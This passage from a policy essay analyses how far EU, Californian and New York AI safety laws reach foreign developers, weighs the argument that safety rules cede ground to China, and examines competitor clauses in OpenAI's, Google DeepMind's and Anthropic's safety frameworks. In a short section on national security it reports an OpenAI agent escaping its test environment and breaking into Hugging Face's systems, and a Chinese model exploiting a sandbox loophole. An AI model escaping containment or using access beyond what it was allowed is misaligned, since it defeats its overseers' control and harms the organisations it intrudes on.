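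Market size is the easiest condition to meet, since the EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers. The regulator's capability is less certain because the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on model providers date only from August 2026. The rules on frontier models are strict by American standards, but the EU has become less willing to keep AI rules strict. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports that by May 2026 EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone the toughest duties on high-risk systems, some of them until 2028. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices, and their rules are separate from those for frontier models.

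Customers in the EU are an inelastic target for regulation because a developer can't move them to another jurisdiction. A model that the developer uses only in its own laboratory is a much more elastic target, because the developer can move that work elsewhere.

Whether a developer can comply for a frontier model only in Europe depends on the duty. It can easily switch a product off for European users or give them a version with fewer features. It can't protect the weights from theft only for Europeans, because a copy stolen in Texas is the same model that Europeans use. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities also produces results that apply everywhere. The duties closest to a developer's self-written safety plan are therefore the most likely to spread beyond Europe.

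Lancieri and colleagues doubt that a Brussels effect will emerge for AI, because other governments consider the technology too important to let a foreign jurisdiction set the rules. That is a good reason to doubt that European rules on data or content will spread, but a weaker one for safety plans, since a government can object to the EU's influence without forbidding its own companies to test their models. If developers do use one safety framework worldwide, EU law can't be the only cause, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law.

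### How long Europeans waited

Developers have often launched products in the EU later than in the United States.

| Product | First public release in the US | Release in the EU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Almost 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude app | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Almost 18 months |
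| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

Some of these gaps had several causes, and a company may launch at home first for reasons unrelated to law. The legal reasons that companies or regulators gave mostly concerned laws other than the AI Act. Ireland's data protection regulator had questions about Bard and asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, after all five products had reached the EU. The table is therefore evidence of how companies respond to European regulation in general, but weak evidence of the burden of a safety framework.

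Meta went further with some of its downloadable models. In 2024 it said it would withhold from the EU a model that could process images, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The licence for the Llama 3.2 image models, released that September, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, and Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025. Europeans could still use finished products that other companies had built with the models.

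In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would cease operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which was still a draft. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Earlier that spring, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored access after four weeks, having added privacy notices and an age check.

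In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, saying that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta stayed in the EU market and remained subject to the Act, so its refusal was closer to what Hirschman called voice (protesting) than to exit (leaving).

No frontier developer appears to have left the EU market over these rules. But almost all the evidence comes from before the Commission could fine model providers. A developer that stayed in 2025 knew the Commission could not yet fine it under the Act for breaking the duties on its models. The first large penalty will be a better test of whether developers want to stay.

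#### Siemens and the threat to invest elsewhere

Siemens, a German industrial company rather than a frontier developer, made one of the clearest threats to divert investment. Techzine reports that its chief executive, Roland Busch, warned that Siemens would increasingly spend its AI money in the United States and China unless the EU changed course. The company had set aside about €1 billion for industrial AI and expected to spend a substantial part of it outside Europe. Busch objected that factory equipment already had its own safety rules and that the AI Act added a second layer of paperwork.

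The Act would still apply if Siemens built the software in America and sold it to a German factory. Building it there could still make sense if European rules also made it harder to develop and test products, or if Siemens expected its American sales to grow faster. Busch had a clear interest in presenting regulation as the main reason, and Techzine gives no breakdown of the spending to check this against.

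The EU has since moved in his direction. Besides the postponement, the amended EU AI Act allows the Commission to limit some duties on high-risk products where other EU safety laws already give equal or better protection. Many companies had asked for relief, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called for more modern rules, so it is hard to say how much the threat to invest elsewhere contributed. The concession at least addresses a specific complaint about duplication, and the overall level of protection must stay the same.

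### Models that never reach the market

A developer may use a model inside the company for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. An unreleased model can still be stolen, and a developer can use it to help build a more capable successor. If the laboratory is in America, a European law that regulates models when they are placed on the market may not cover this internal use.

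Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, looks for ways the Act might apply to AI systems that developers use internally. The Act covers systems a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, which could include a tool an American developer gives to its staff in Dublin. Those staff might also count as users located in the EU. If the system runs in California and sends research results to colleagues in Paris, its output is arguably used in the Union.

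The main difficulty is that the duties on frontier developers concern models, and Article 2 covers models only when a company places them on the market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before that point. Pistillo replies that developers usually build a model into a system with tools and permissions, and a recital in the Act suggests that such a model should count as being on the market. He calls the question open. The same recital also exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

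Even if Pistillo is right, all these readings require some connection to the EU. A developer could cut that connection by denying its European offices access to the model and its results, which is far cheaper than relocating. Hiding the model's influence on later products would be harder. Under the code of practice, a developer that releases a model must report how it expects to use the model in developing others, and outline how it plans to use AI to improve the model over the next six months. It must also assess risks across a model's whole life, including the period before release. The AI Office may therefore learn something about internal use, but mostly after it has happened and only from developers that eventually sell something in Europe.

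California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use by requiring risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Mayer Brown, 2025). Since several frontier laboratories are in California, the law covers much of what EU law may miss.

Legislators could also attach a law to potential harm. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a British law cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country, even if nobody had sold those systems there. Britain would have trouble inspecting or punishing a company with no staff, customers or assets in its territory. The paper therefore recommends that Britain rely on credible foreign regulators where it can and use its direct power only in emergencies. Britain has yet to pass such a law.

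### Weights that anyone can download

Europeans can download model weights that developers release abroad, and nobody can recall the copies. The AI Act still covers many such releases. It exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk, so a Chinese company that offers a frontier model to European businesses for free has much the same duties as one that charges.

If the developer's licence excludes the EU, as Meta's did, someone there may use the model anyway. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider, so the duties fall on a company within the EU's reach. But that company didn't train the model, may not have the original test results, and can't secure weights that are already public. Neither the licence nor the guidelines are likely to deter a criminal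 who downloads the model for private use.

Caputo and colleagues suggest offering developers of downloadable models free evaluations and safety certificates. The offer might attract a company that wants European customers to trust it, but it gives nothing to a developer that doesn't care about the EU market. The weights may also already be public by the time an evaluation finds a problem. In these cases, a rule that applies where the developer trains the model has an advantage over one that applies where people use it.

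### Markets too small to matter

A law that applies to sales can impose costs only up to what the market is worth to the developer. If a country provides 0.5 of a developer's total value of 100 and requires a separate safety report that costs 1, the developer will stop selling there. In 2023, Meta gave up part of a fairly large market when it removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers for links, though it kept the rest of both services running.

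The country can do much better if it accepts a report the developer already writes for another jurisdiction. If the extra cost is 0.05, the developer will probably stay. Even New York, a large market, took this approach when it amended the RAISE Act to match California's definitions. But a small country that does this can't make its safety rules much stricter than those of the jurisdiction it copies.

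### What one American state may demand

American states also face constitutional limits on their reach. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. A California law gave artists a royalty when their work was resold, and it applied to sales by California residents even when the sale took place entirely in another state. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down that part of the law.

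The Supreme Court gave states more freedom to regulate in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork eaten in the state came from elsewhere. The Court rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it changes how people do business in other states. An Iowa farmer who didn't want to comply could still sell his pork outside California.

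A requirement that developers publish a safety framework to sell AI services in California looks much like the pork rule. The requirement applies equally to local and out-of-state developers, and writing and following one plan is a modest burden for a company with revenue above $500 million. A challenger could still argue that the burden on trade outweighs the benefit to Californians. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce.

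The duty to report on internal use is harder to defend once a laboratory has left California. While the researchers work in San Francisco, California is regulating activity within its borders. If they move to Austin and use a model only there, California would be regulating conduct in Texas that involves no sale to a Californian, which is closer to the art case. California could reply that a stolen or uncontrolled model might harm its residents wherever it was running, but no court has settled whether that risk is enough. Moving to Texas would leave most of a developer's duties under SB 53 in place, but it might free the developer from reporting on its most secret models, which it uses only internally.

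## The foreign-rival argument, premise by premise

The foreign-rival argument doesn't assume that anyone will move, so a legislator can't answer it by pointing to the data centres, staff and export controls that tie a developer to the United States.

### The argument at its strongest

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects many statements of the argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America would beat China by out-innovating it, and that legislators should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that President Biden's executive order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, to which his own answer was "Obviously not". OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security and that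 the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post on 21 September 2026, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026).

The foreign-rival argument is serious. It rests on the premises that advanced AI will transform intelligence gathering, cyber operations and military planning, and that an early lead compounds, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2018. It also rests on the premise that China is only months behind. If these premises hold, a safety rule that slows American developers but doesn't bind Chinese ones would shrink the American lead. If the Chinese developer is also less careful, the rule could leave the world less safe than no rule.

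Five premises have to hold:

1. The rule slows the regulated developer materially.
2. The rival's own government doesn't slow it as much.
3. The lead is small enough for the delay to matter.
4. The rival's gain does more harm than the lost safety would.
5. No other measure protects the lead at lower cost.

The premises can hold for one rule and fail for another, so they need to be tested against specific rules rather than "regulation" in general. Abiri tests the assumptions that a lead lasts, that oversight seriously slows development, and that arriving first makes a country safer.

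### What a safety plan costs in money and time

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what the developer of a general-purpose model would have spent to comply with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which was stricter than the final law. The Future Society, a think tank that wanted strict rules, counted only work beyond what developers already did: five extra staff testing each model for three to five months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the estimate was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of roughly €2 billion. The share was 1.34% for a model trained with a hundredth as many operations, because much of the cost is fixed.

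These percentages are low partly because the investment includes buying all the chips, which a developer can reuse. Measured against a tenth of that investment, the largest model's bill would still be only about 0.7%.

Rinehart (2025), a critic of New York's RAISE Act, also got low estimates of the compliance burden. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, he asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the work it would create for a frontier developer. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Even at $500 an hour, the highest figure comes to $1.4 million, less than 0.3% of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin. Language models' guesses about a draft bill are weak evidence, and Rinehart himself took the wide range as a sign that nobody could predict the cost. He also thinks official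 estimates tend to be too low. But the actual work would have to be many times what the models estimated before it noticeably slowed a frontier developer.

Yew and colleagues cite a much higher estimate for the AI Act, up to 17% of development costs. That figure isn't specific to frontier models, and a fixed cost is a far larger share of a small project's budget.

The laws that passed are also close to what developers were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law. OpenAI had other reasons to want one national law, but it would hardly have proposed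 these duties if it thought they would make it lose the lead.

A rule that costs little to follow can still cause a long delay. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that the release report required by SB 53 covers a model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. The developer can write most of the report while it finishes testing, so this requirement should add days at most. The law can cause a longer delay if the developer has promised in its own framework not to release a model until a safeguard works, because SB 53 requires it to keep that promise.

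New York's legislature passed a more demanding version of the RAISE Act before the state aligned it with California's SB 53. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the earlier version prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", while SB 53 contained no such prohibition. A developer unsure how a court would read those words might have spent months on extra tests.

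Official approval takes longer still. Britain's offshore regulator allows itself up to 180 days to decide on a production platform's safety case. Abiri cites American drug regulation as proof that good procedures save time, since the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months after 2012. Even after that improvement, the wait would be very long for an AI model. So whether a rule materially slows a developer depends mostly on whether the developer has to wait for permission.

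### What China requires of its developers

Sacks was wrong if he meant that China does not regulate AI. It has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022 and generative AI since August 2023. Under the 2023 measures, as Abiri describes them, a company offering a chatbot to the public must file its algorithm with the authorities, undergo a security assessment and keep the model's output in line with "core socialist values". The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, screens large models before they reach the public. This is much closer to the power to refuse a safety case than any power California has.

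The screening has delayed at least one important product. Baidu, a Chinese search company, waited roughly six months for regulators to finish assessing its chatbot ERNIE Bot before it could release it. The process then became faster, and Abiri says most leading models cleared it within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, so registration has evidently not stifled competition.

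Scholars disagree about how heavy this burden is. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri cites, calls the 2023 measures "quite heavy-handed" and reports that analysts in China have warned the measures may slow domestic companies more than Western ones. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over European and American rivals. Both could be right, because the rules are strict about what a chatbot tells the public and much looser about how a developer works. The government dropped a plan to license every service in advance, and the final measures cover only products for the public, so a Chinese developer can train a model and use it in its own laboratory without going through the process.

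China has started to discuss the dangers that American safety frameworks cover. According to Thorbecke, the country's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, warns that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" and raises the question of whether this could exceed human control. She concludes that China's "burdensome regulations" leave Washington without an excuse for inaction. Her conclusion is too strong for some rules, because the framework is a policy document and its warnings don't oblige developers to test for dangerous capabilities or protect their weights. An American rule that delayed public launches would have a Chinese counterpart, but a rule about models used only inside the laboratory probably wouldn't.

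### A lead of about four months

No single figure shows how far American models lead Chinese ones, because the available measures compare different things. The first three rows come from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as Abiri reports it. The fourth comes from a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The last is an estimate that ChinaTechNews.com reports alongside comments by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

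| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two models' answers people prefer | 9.3% in January 2024, 1.7% in February 2025 |
| MMLU | Scores on multiple-choice questions in academic subjects | 17.5 points at the end of 2023, 0.3 a year later |
| MATH | Scores on competition mathematics | 24.3 points at the end of 2023, 1.6 a year later |
| Mozilla's estimate | How far open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones | Just over 4 months in September 2026 |
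| Computing power | Capacity to train and run models | China has about a tenth as much |

The test scores are out of date. They also exaggerate how fast China caught up, because two models that answer nearly every question correctly will look equal even if one is much better at harder work. Mozilla's estimate is recent and uses a unit that suits the argument, but it covers open-weight models, many but not all of which are Chinese. It leaves out Chinese models with private weights, which might be closer to the frontier, and unreleased American models, which might be further ahead. Four months is a reasonable working figure, but it could easily be wrong by a month or two.

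Suppose the best American developer leads by 17 weeks and releases two models a year. The next table shows its lead in released models under five hypothetical rules. A negative number means the rival has released a comparable model first.

| Invented rule | Lead after one model | Lead after six models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paperwork that costs 0.07% of the developer's working time | 17 weeks | 17 weeks |
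| Three-week wait before each release, while research continues | 14 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Three-week halt to research for each model | 14 weeks | −1 week |
| The same halt, but it also costs the rival half as much time | 15.5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Six-month official review of each model, while research continues | −9 weeks | −9 weeks |

In the first row, the developer loses about six hours a year. In the second, researchers start on the next model while officials or customers wait for the last one, so the delay doesn't accumulate. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends separating research from release in this way, so that laboratories can push ahead but must test thoroughly before wide release. A halt to research does much more damage, because the developer loses another three weeks with every model and its lead is gone in three years.

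The fourth row allows for distillation from American models. According to Sheehan, Beijing relies on distillation because it is short of computing power. ChinaTechNews.com summarises an analysis that compares America to a speedboat towing China on water skis, so that both slow down together. If that were entirely true, slowing the American frontier would not shrink America's lead. But Chinese laboratories also do their own research, so I expect the truth lies between the third and fourth rows.

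A six-month review would let the rival release a better model than any the developer had released, which is a valid objection to copying the offshore timetable for AI models. The developer would still have a better model than the rival's in its laboratory, and the government could use it for defence during the review. A company that loses customers because of the delay has a valid complaint, but it concerns business rather than defence.

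Advocates of deregulation argue from a small lead that every week matters, while Abiri concludes that a lead that vanishes in months isn't worth giving up safety oversight for. His conclusion is stronger if AI progress has no finish line, because a country four months ahead today will have to earn that lead again next year. It is weaker if the leader can at some point become impossible to catch, for example because its AI systems have begun to improve themselves faster than followers can improve theirs. Nobody has shown where such a point lies, or that a few months' lead would be enough to reach it safely.

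### When the rival's gain outweighs the safety lost

The national-security case starts from deterrence. A country with a clear technical advantage may never need to fight, because its adversaries can see they would lose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that stopping American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". By September 2026 he wanted frontier AI development to slow, though Observer notes that he also proposed restricting the transfer of advanced chips to China.

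Abiri replies that racing without safeguards makes the leading country less secure, and he divides the danger into three periods. In the near term, AI helps hostile states and criminals break into computer systems and spread disinformation. Later, it could help small groups design and make biological weapons, which used to require a state laboratory. In the long term, competing developers could build systems that no one can control. An attacker with access to a capable model can cause any of this harm without winning the race.

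Events in 2026 support part of his case. On 10 September Anthropic said that foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for cyber operations, surveillance and fraud, and to support weapons development. It described five cases that could have supported biological weapons. These users depended on an American company's model, so its safeguards directly defended against them.

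The argument's assumption that the American developer is the careful one also looks doubtful. As Thorbecke recounts, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chinese systems have shown similar behaviour. During a cybersecurity test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in the sandbox meant to contain it. These incidents don't show which country's developers are safer overall, but the American one makes it hard to treat an American lead as a substitute for safeguards.

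Abiri's case has two weaknesses. He attacks the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk, but someone can oppose a particular bill without believing that. They could support published safety plans and still think a six-month review gives up too much. Abiri's evidence that capabilities spread quickly also counts against him. If a Chinese open-weight model catches up in four months, an attacker can download it and remove whatever safeguards it has, so unless an American safety rule also slows the followers, it may delay attackers by only four months. That is long enough to repair many software flaws but much too short to prepare for a new pathogen.

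I don't think the national-security argument works against a rule that causes a delay of hours or days, because a rival can do very little with a few hours. The argument deserves serious consideration when a rule would cause a delay of months.

### Protecting the lead in other ways

If Sheehan is right that China turned to distillation because it lacks computing power, chip controls already protect more of America's lead than weakening a safety plan could. But Nvidia expected new chip restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025, thousands of times the Future Society's estimate for one model. The United States has already accepted that cost, which falls on chip makers whether or not developers also have to write safety frameworks.

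Abiri doubts that the controls work. Besides stockpiling chips and renting them abroad, Chinese companies learned to use fewer of them. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 for $6 million, compared with about $100 million for American competitors, although its full development costs were probably much higher. Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But patents are a poor guide to how many chips a Chinese laboratory can get, and a laboratory that does well with few chips would presumably do better with more. His stronger point is that the gap in performance narrowed even though America had about ten times the computing power.

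Some developers want tighter export controls. OpenAI reportedly supports a bipartisan effort in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many developers' safety concerns are sincere but that they also have a commercial interest, since cheaper open-weight models threaten their business. A developer that uses China as a reason to avoid regulation may also have a commercial interest in doing so.

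Better security may be the cheapest way to protect a lead. An intruder stole details of OpenAI's internal work in 2023, and someone who copied the weights of its best model could erase a four-month lead in an afternoon. Complying with the security duties in the EU's AI Act could lengthen the lead. Security against theft wouldn't stop distillation, in which a rival trains its model on answers that any paying customer can get. To stop that, a developer would have to detect and block the accounts used for it.

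Immigration policy could also help. In 2022, 47% of leading AI researchers had done their undergraduate studies in China, according to figures Abiri cites. Letting more of them work in America would strengthen its laboratories without weakening safety rules.

### The older version about steel and chemicals

Steel and chemical producers make much the same argument about imports. They say that a pollution rule imposes costs that foreign plants don't have to pay, so customers will switch to imports and the pollution will continue somewhere else. Their argument has the same five premises, except that the rule raises prices instead of causing a delay.

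The evidence for the industrial version is modest, especially for the immobile industries that Ederington and colleagues studied. A 2017 review that Abiri cites concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde made the stronger claim that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that partly or fully repay the cost of complying. Abiri's favourite example is California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, which he credits with helping to create Tesla. The example is a weak guide to how SB 53 will affect innovation, because the California requirement created a market for a new product and a duty to publish a safety framework does nothing comparable.

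A government can also protect a steelmaker without relaxing the rule, by putting a tariff on imports roughly equal to what the rule costs domestic producers. A tariff on Chinese AI services might protect American developers' sales at home, but it couldn't make up for three weeks of lost research.

Steelmakers also appeal to national security, and the United States justified its 2018 steel tariffs on that ground. But a country needs only a certain amount of steel for its defence, and can keep enough mills open to produce it even if foreign mills are better and cheaper. In the AI version of the argument, coming second is itself the danger, so no amount of domestic capacity is enough. The argument therefore applies whether the country has a small lead that it could lose or a large one that could shrink.

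The government also plays a different role in AI. When a steel company claims that a rule will ruin it, officials can ask for its accounts and compare them with its rivals'. In AI, the president and his advisers have made the foreign-rival argument themselves, and China's leaders speak similarly of seizing the technological high ground. A developer can benefit from this without threatening to leave or proving that the rule would slow it down, and a sceptical legislator has to argue with the White House as well as the company.

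Yet Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, probably a longer interruption than SB 53's paperwork will ever cause. The same White House accepted that interruption because it thought the risk was serious enough.

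## Competitor clauses in developers' own safety frameworks

Frontier developers also apply the argument about rivals to their own safeguards. A competitor clause in a developer's safety framework lets the developer relax a safeguard because of what other developers do, at home or abroad. Such a clause matters more once a law requires the developer to follow its framework, because the exception may then have legal force along with the promise.

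### What the frameworks allow

OpenAI adopted the clearest competitor clause in April 2025. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions. It would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

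Fortune reported that the line drew criticism. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the announcement doesn't commit it to restoring a safeguard if the rival later adds one. The clause may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

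Google DeepMind's version is broader because it does not require a rival to have released anything dangerous. Its February 2025 framework recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, on the grounds that they do society little good unless every relevant developer applies them. Under the framework, Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reached the most serious risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes that Meta listed. A model that only matches one already on the internet arguably enables nothing uniquely, so a rival's release could reduce what Meta had to do without Meta invoking any exception. Under its framework of August 2025, xAI, now SpaceXAI, would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty of the dangerous requests in a test. That limit is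 fixed even if a rival releases a less safe model, although the company can rewrite it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities exceeded what its safety procedures could handle, as quoted by PC Gamer. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote contained a competitor clause. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The pledge was therefore never quite unconditional, though many readers thought it was.

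A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

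The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic turned some future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including security meant to withstand most hacking by leading states. It also began publishing regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals. GovAI's initial reaction was still "rather negative".

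The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every developer's safety commitments as worthless. He asks why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic can't. The critics have a good point, because a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before anything had tested it. But if the company would have broken the promise under pressure anyway, legislators are better off knowing that now.

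The policy now contains three commitments that depend on rivals. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is about to | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
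| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close rival that is careless or whose safeguards Anthropic can't assess. Anthropic promises no delay in either case, although a close race with a careless rival is probably the most dangerous situation. The policy also doesn't define "significant lead", so it is unclear whether a lead of about four months would count.

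If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, it must still publish its comparison with them, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report, whereas normally the chief executive and one other officer decide. A revision in April 2026 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but none of the four revisions up to July restored the duty to pause.

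Both companies held back later that year. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. The company complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* notes that Dario Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay that set out the 14-day wait. The difference may show how much longer Anthropic would wait under a common rule than it will alone, though he said the company might lengthen its own wait. Developers evidently sometimes pause without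 having pledged to, but outsiders cannot rely on them to do so.

### When holding back adds little safety

The case for competitor clauses rests mostly on marginal risk, the extra danger that one developer's model adds to what already exists. If anyone can download a model that helps design a pathogen, an attacker blocked by a second developer's safeguards will use that model instead, so the safeguards burden the second developer while protecting almost nobody.

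This can be true of a single release and still be a bad rule for the whole industry. Suppose five developers have equally capable models and each can keep or drop a safeguard (the chances in this table are invented). An attacker needs only one unprotected model, but an accident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, can happen separately at each company that drops the safeguard.

| Developers without the safeguard | Chance of a disastrous attack | Chance of a disastrous accident |
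|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 12% | 22.6% |

Once four developers have dropped the safeguard, the fifth adds only half a percentage point to the chance of an attack. When all five have dropped it, each can truthfully say that restoring it alone would achieve almost nothing, but if all five restored it, the chance would fall by 11 points. Their individual contributions add up to only 2.5 points, so no single developer appears to be responsible for most of the added risk.

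For accidents, the reasoning fails even for a single developer. The fifth careless developer adds 4.1 percentage points to the risk of an accident, nearly as much as the 5 it would have added if the other four had been careful. A rival's carelessness is therefore a much better excuse for relaxing a filter on questions about pathogens than for relaxing the controls on a model inside the laboratory.

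Even for attacks, the first unprotected model has to be a real substitute for a protected one, and it may not be if it is less capable, harder to obtain or soon repaired. Anthropic's objection to the Fable 5 order depended on such substitutes, since the company argued that other public models could find the same flaws.

A moving baseline also lets risk accumulate. Suppose a developer may release any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from models already available. Eight successive releases could each meet that limit and together more than double the risk. A fixed baseline prevents this. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons compares what a team could do with a model's help to what it could do if, for example, the best AI models available were those of 2023.

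Besides the marginal risk argument, Anthropic claims that a careful developer does good by being at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices spread when job candidates, customers and the press reward them. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic also induces others to race. Any developer that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals, as several probably do, can use Amodei's argument to justify continuing.

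### The British test

British operators must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949, after an unsupported mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner called Edwards. The mine's owner could leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it required was grossly disproportionate to the risk. An operator will probably have to fit a new £2 million valve that would prevent expected harm worth £1 million. In a prosecution, the operator has to prove that a further precaution wasn't reasonably practicable.

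Under HSE's guidance on the test, an operator may count the cost of installing and running a safety measure, and any business it loses if it has to shut the plant for the installation. It may not consider whether it can afford the measure or whether the project would still make a profit.

Competitors' conduct matters more, but it mostly weakens an operator's case for leaving out a precaution. HSE normally expects a company to follow recognised good practice in its industry, so a precaution is harder to refuse once rivals have adopted it. But HSE decides which practices are good enough, and it warns companies in its guidance not to assume that a universal practice meets the legal test, so an operator can't justify leaving out a gas detector by showing that nobody else has one.

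The British test would still allow some marginal-risk reasoning, because it depends on how much risk a precaution removes. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere for free, an expensive filter might fail the test. However, the developer would have to prove to a regulator that the same help was available, and couldn't also argue that it feared losing customers to a less careful rival. Marginal-risk arguments rarely arise for refineries, because an explosion at a neighbouring plant doesn't make a refinery's own explosion any less harmful.

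### What a developer is bound to do

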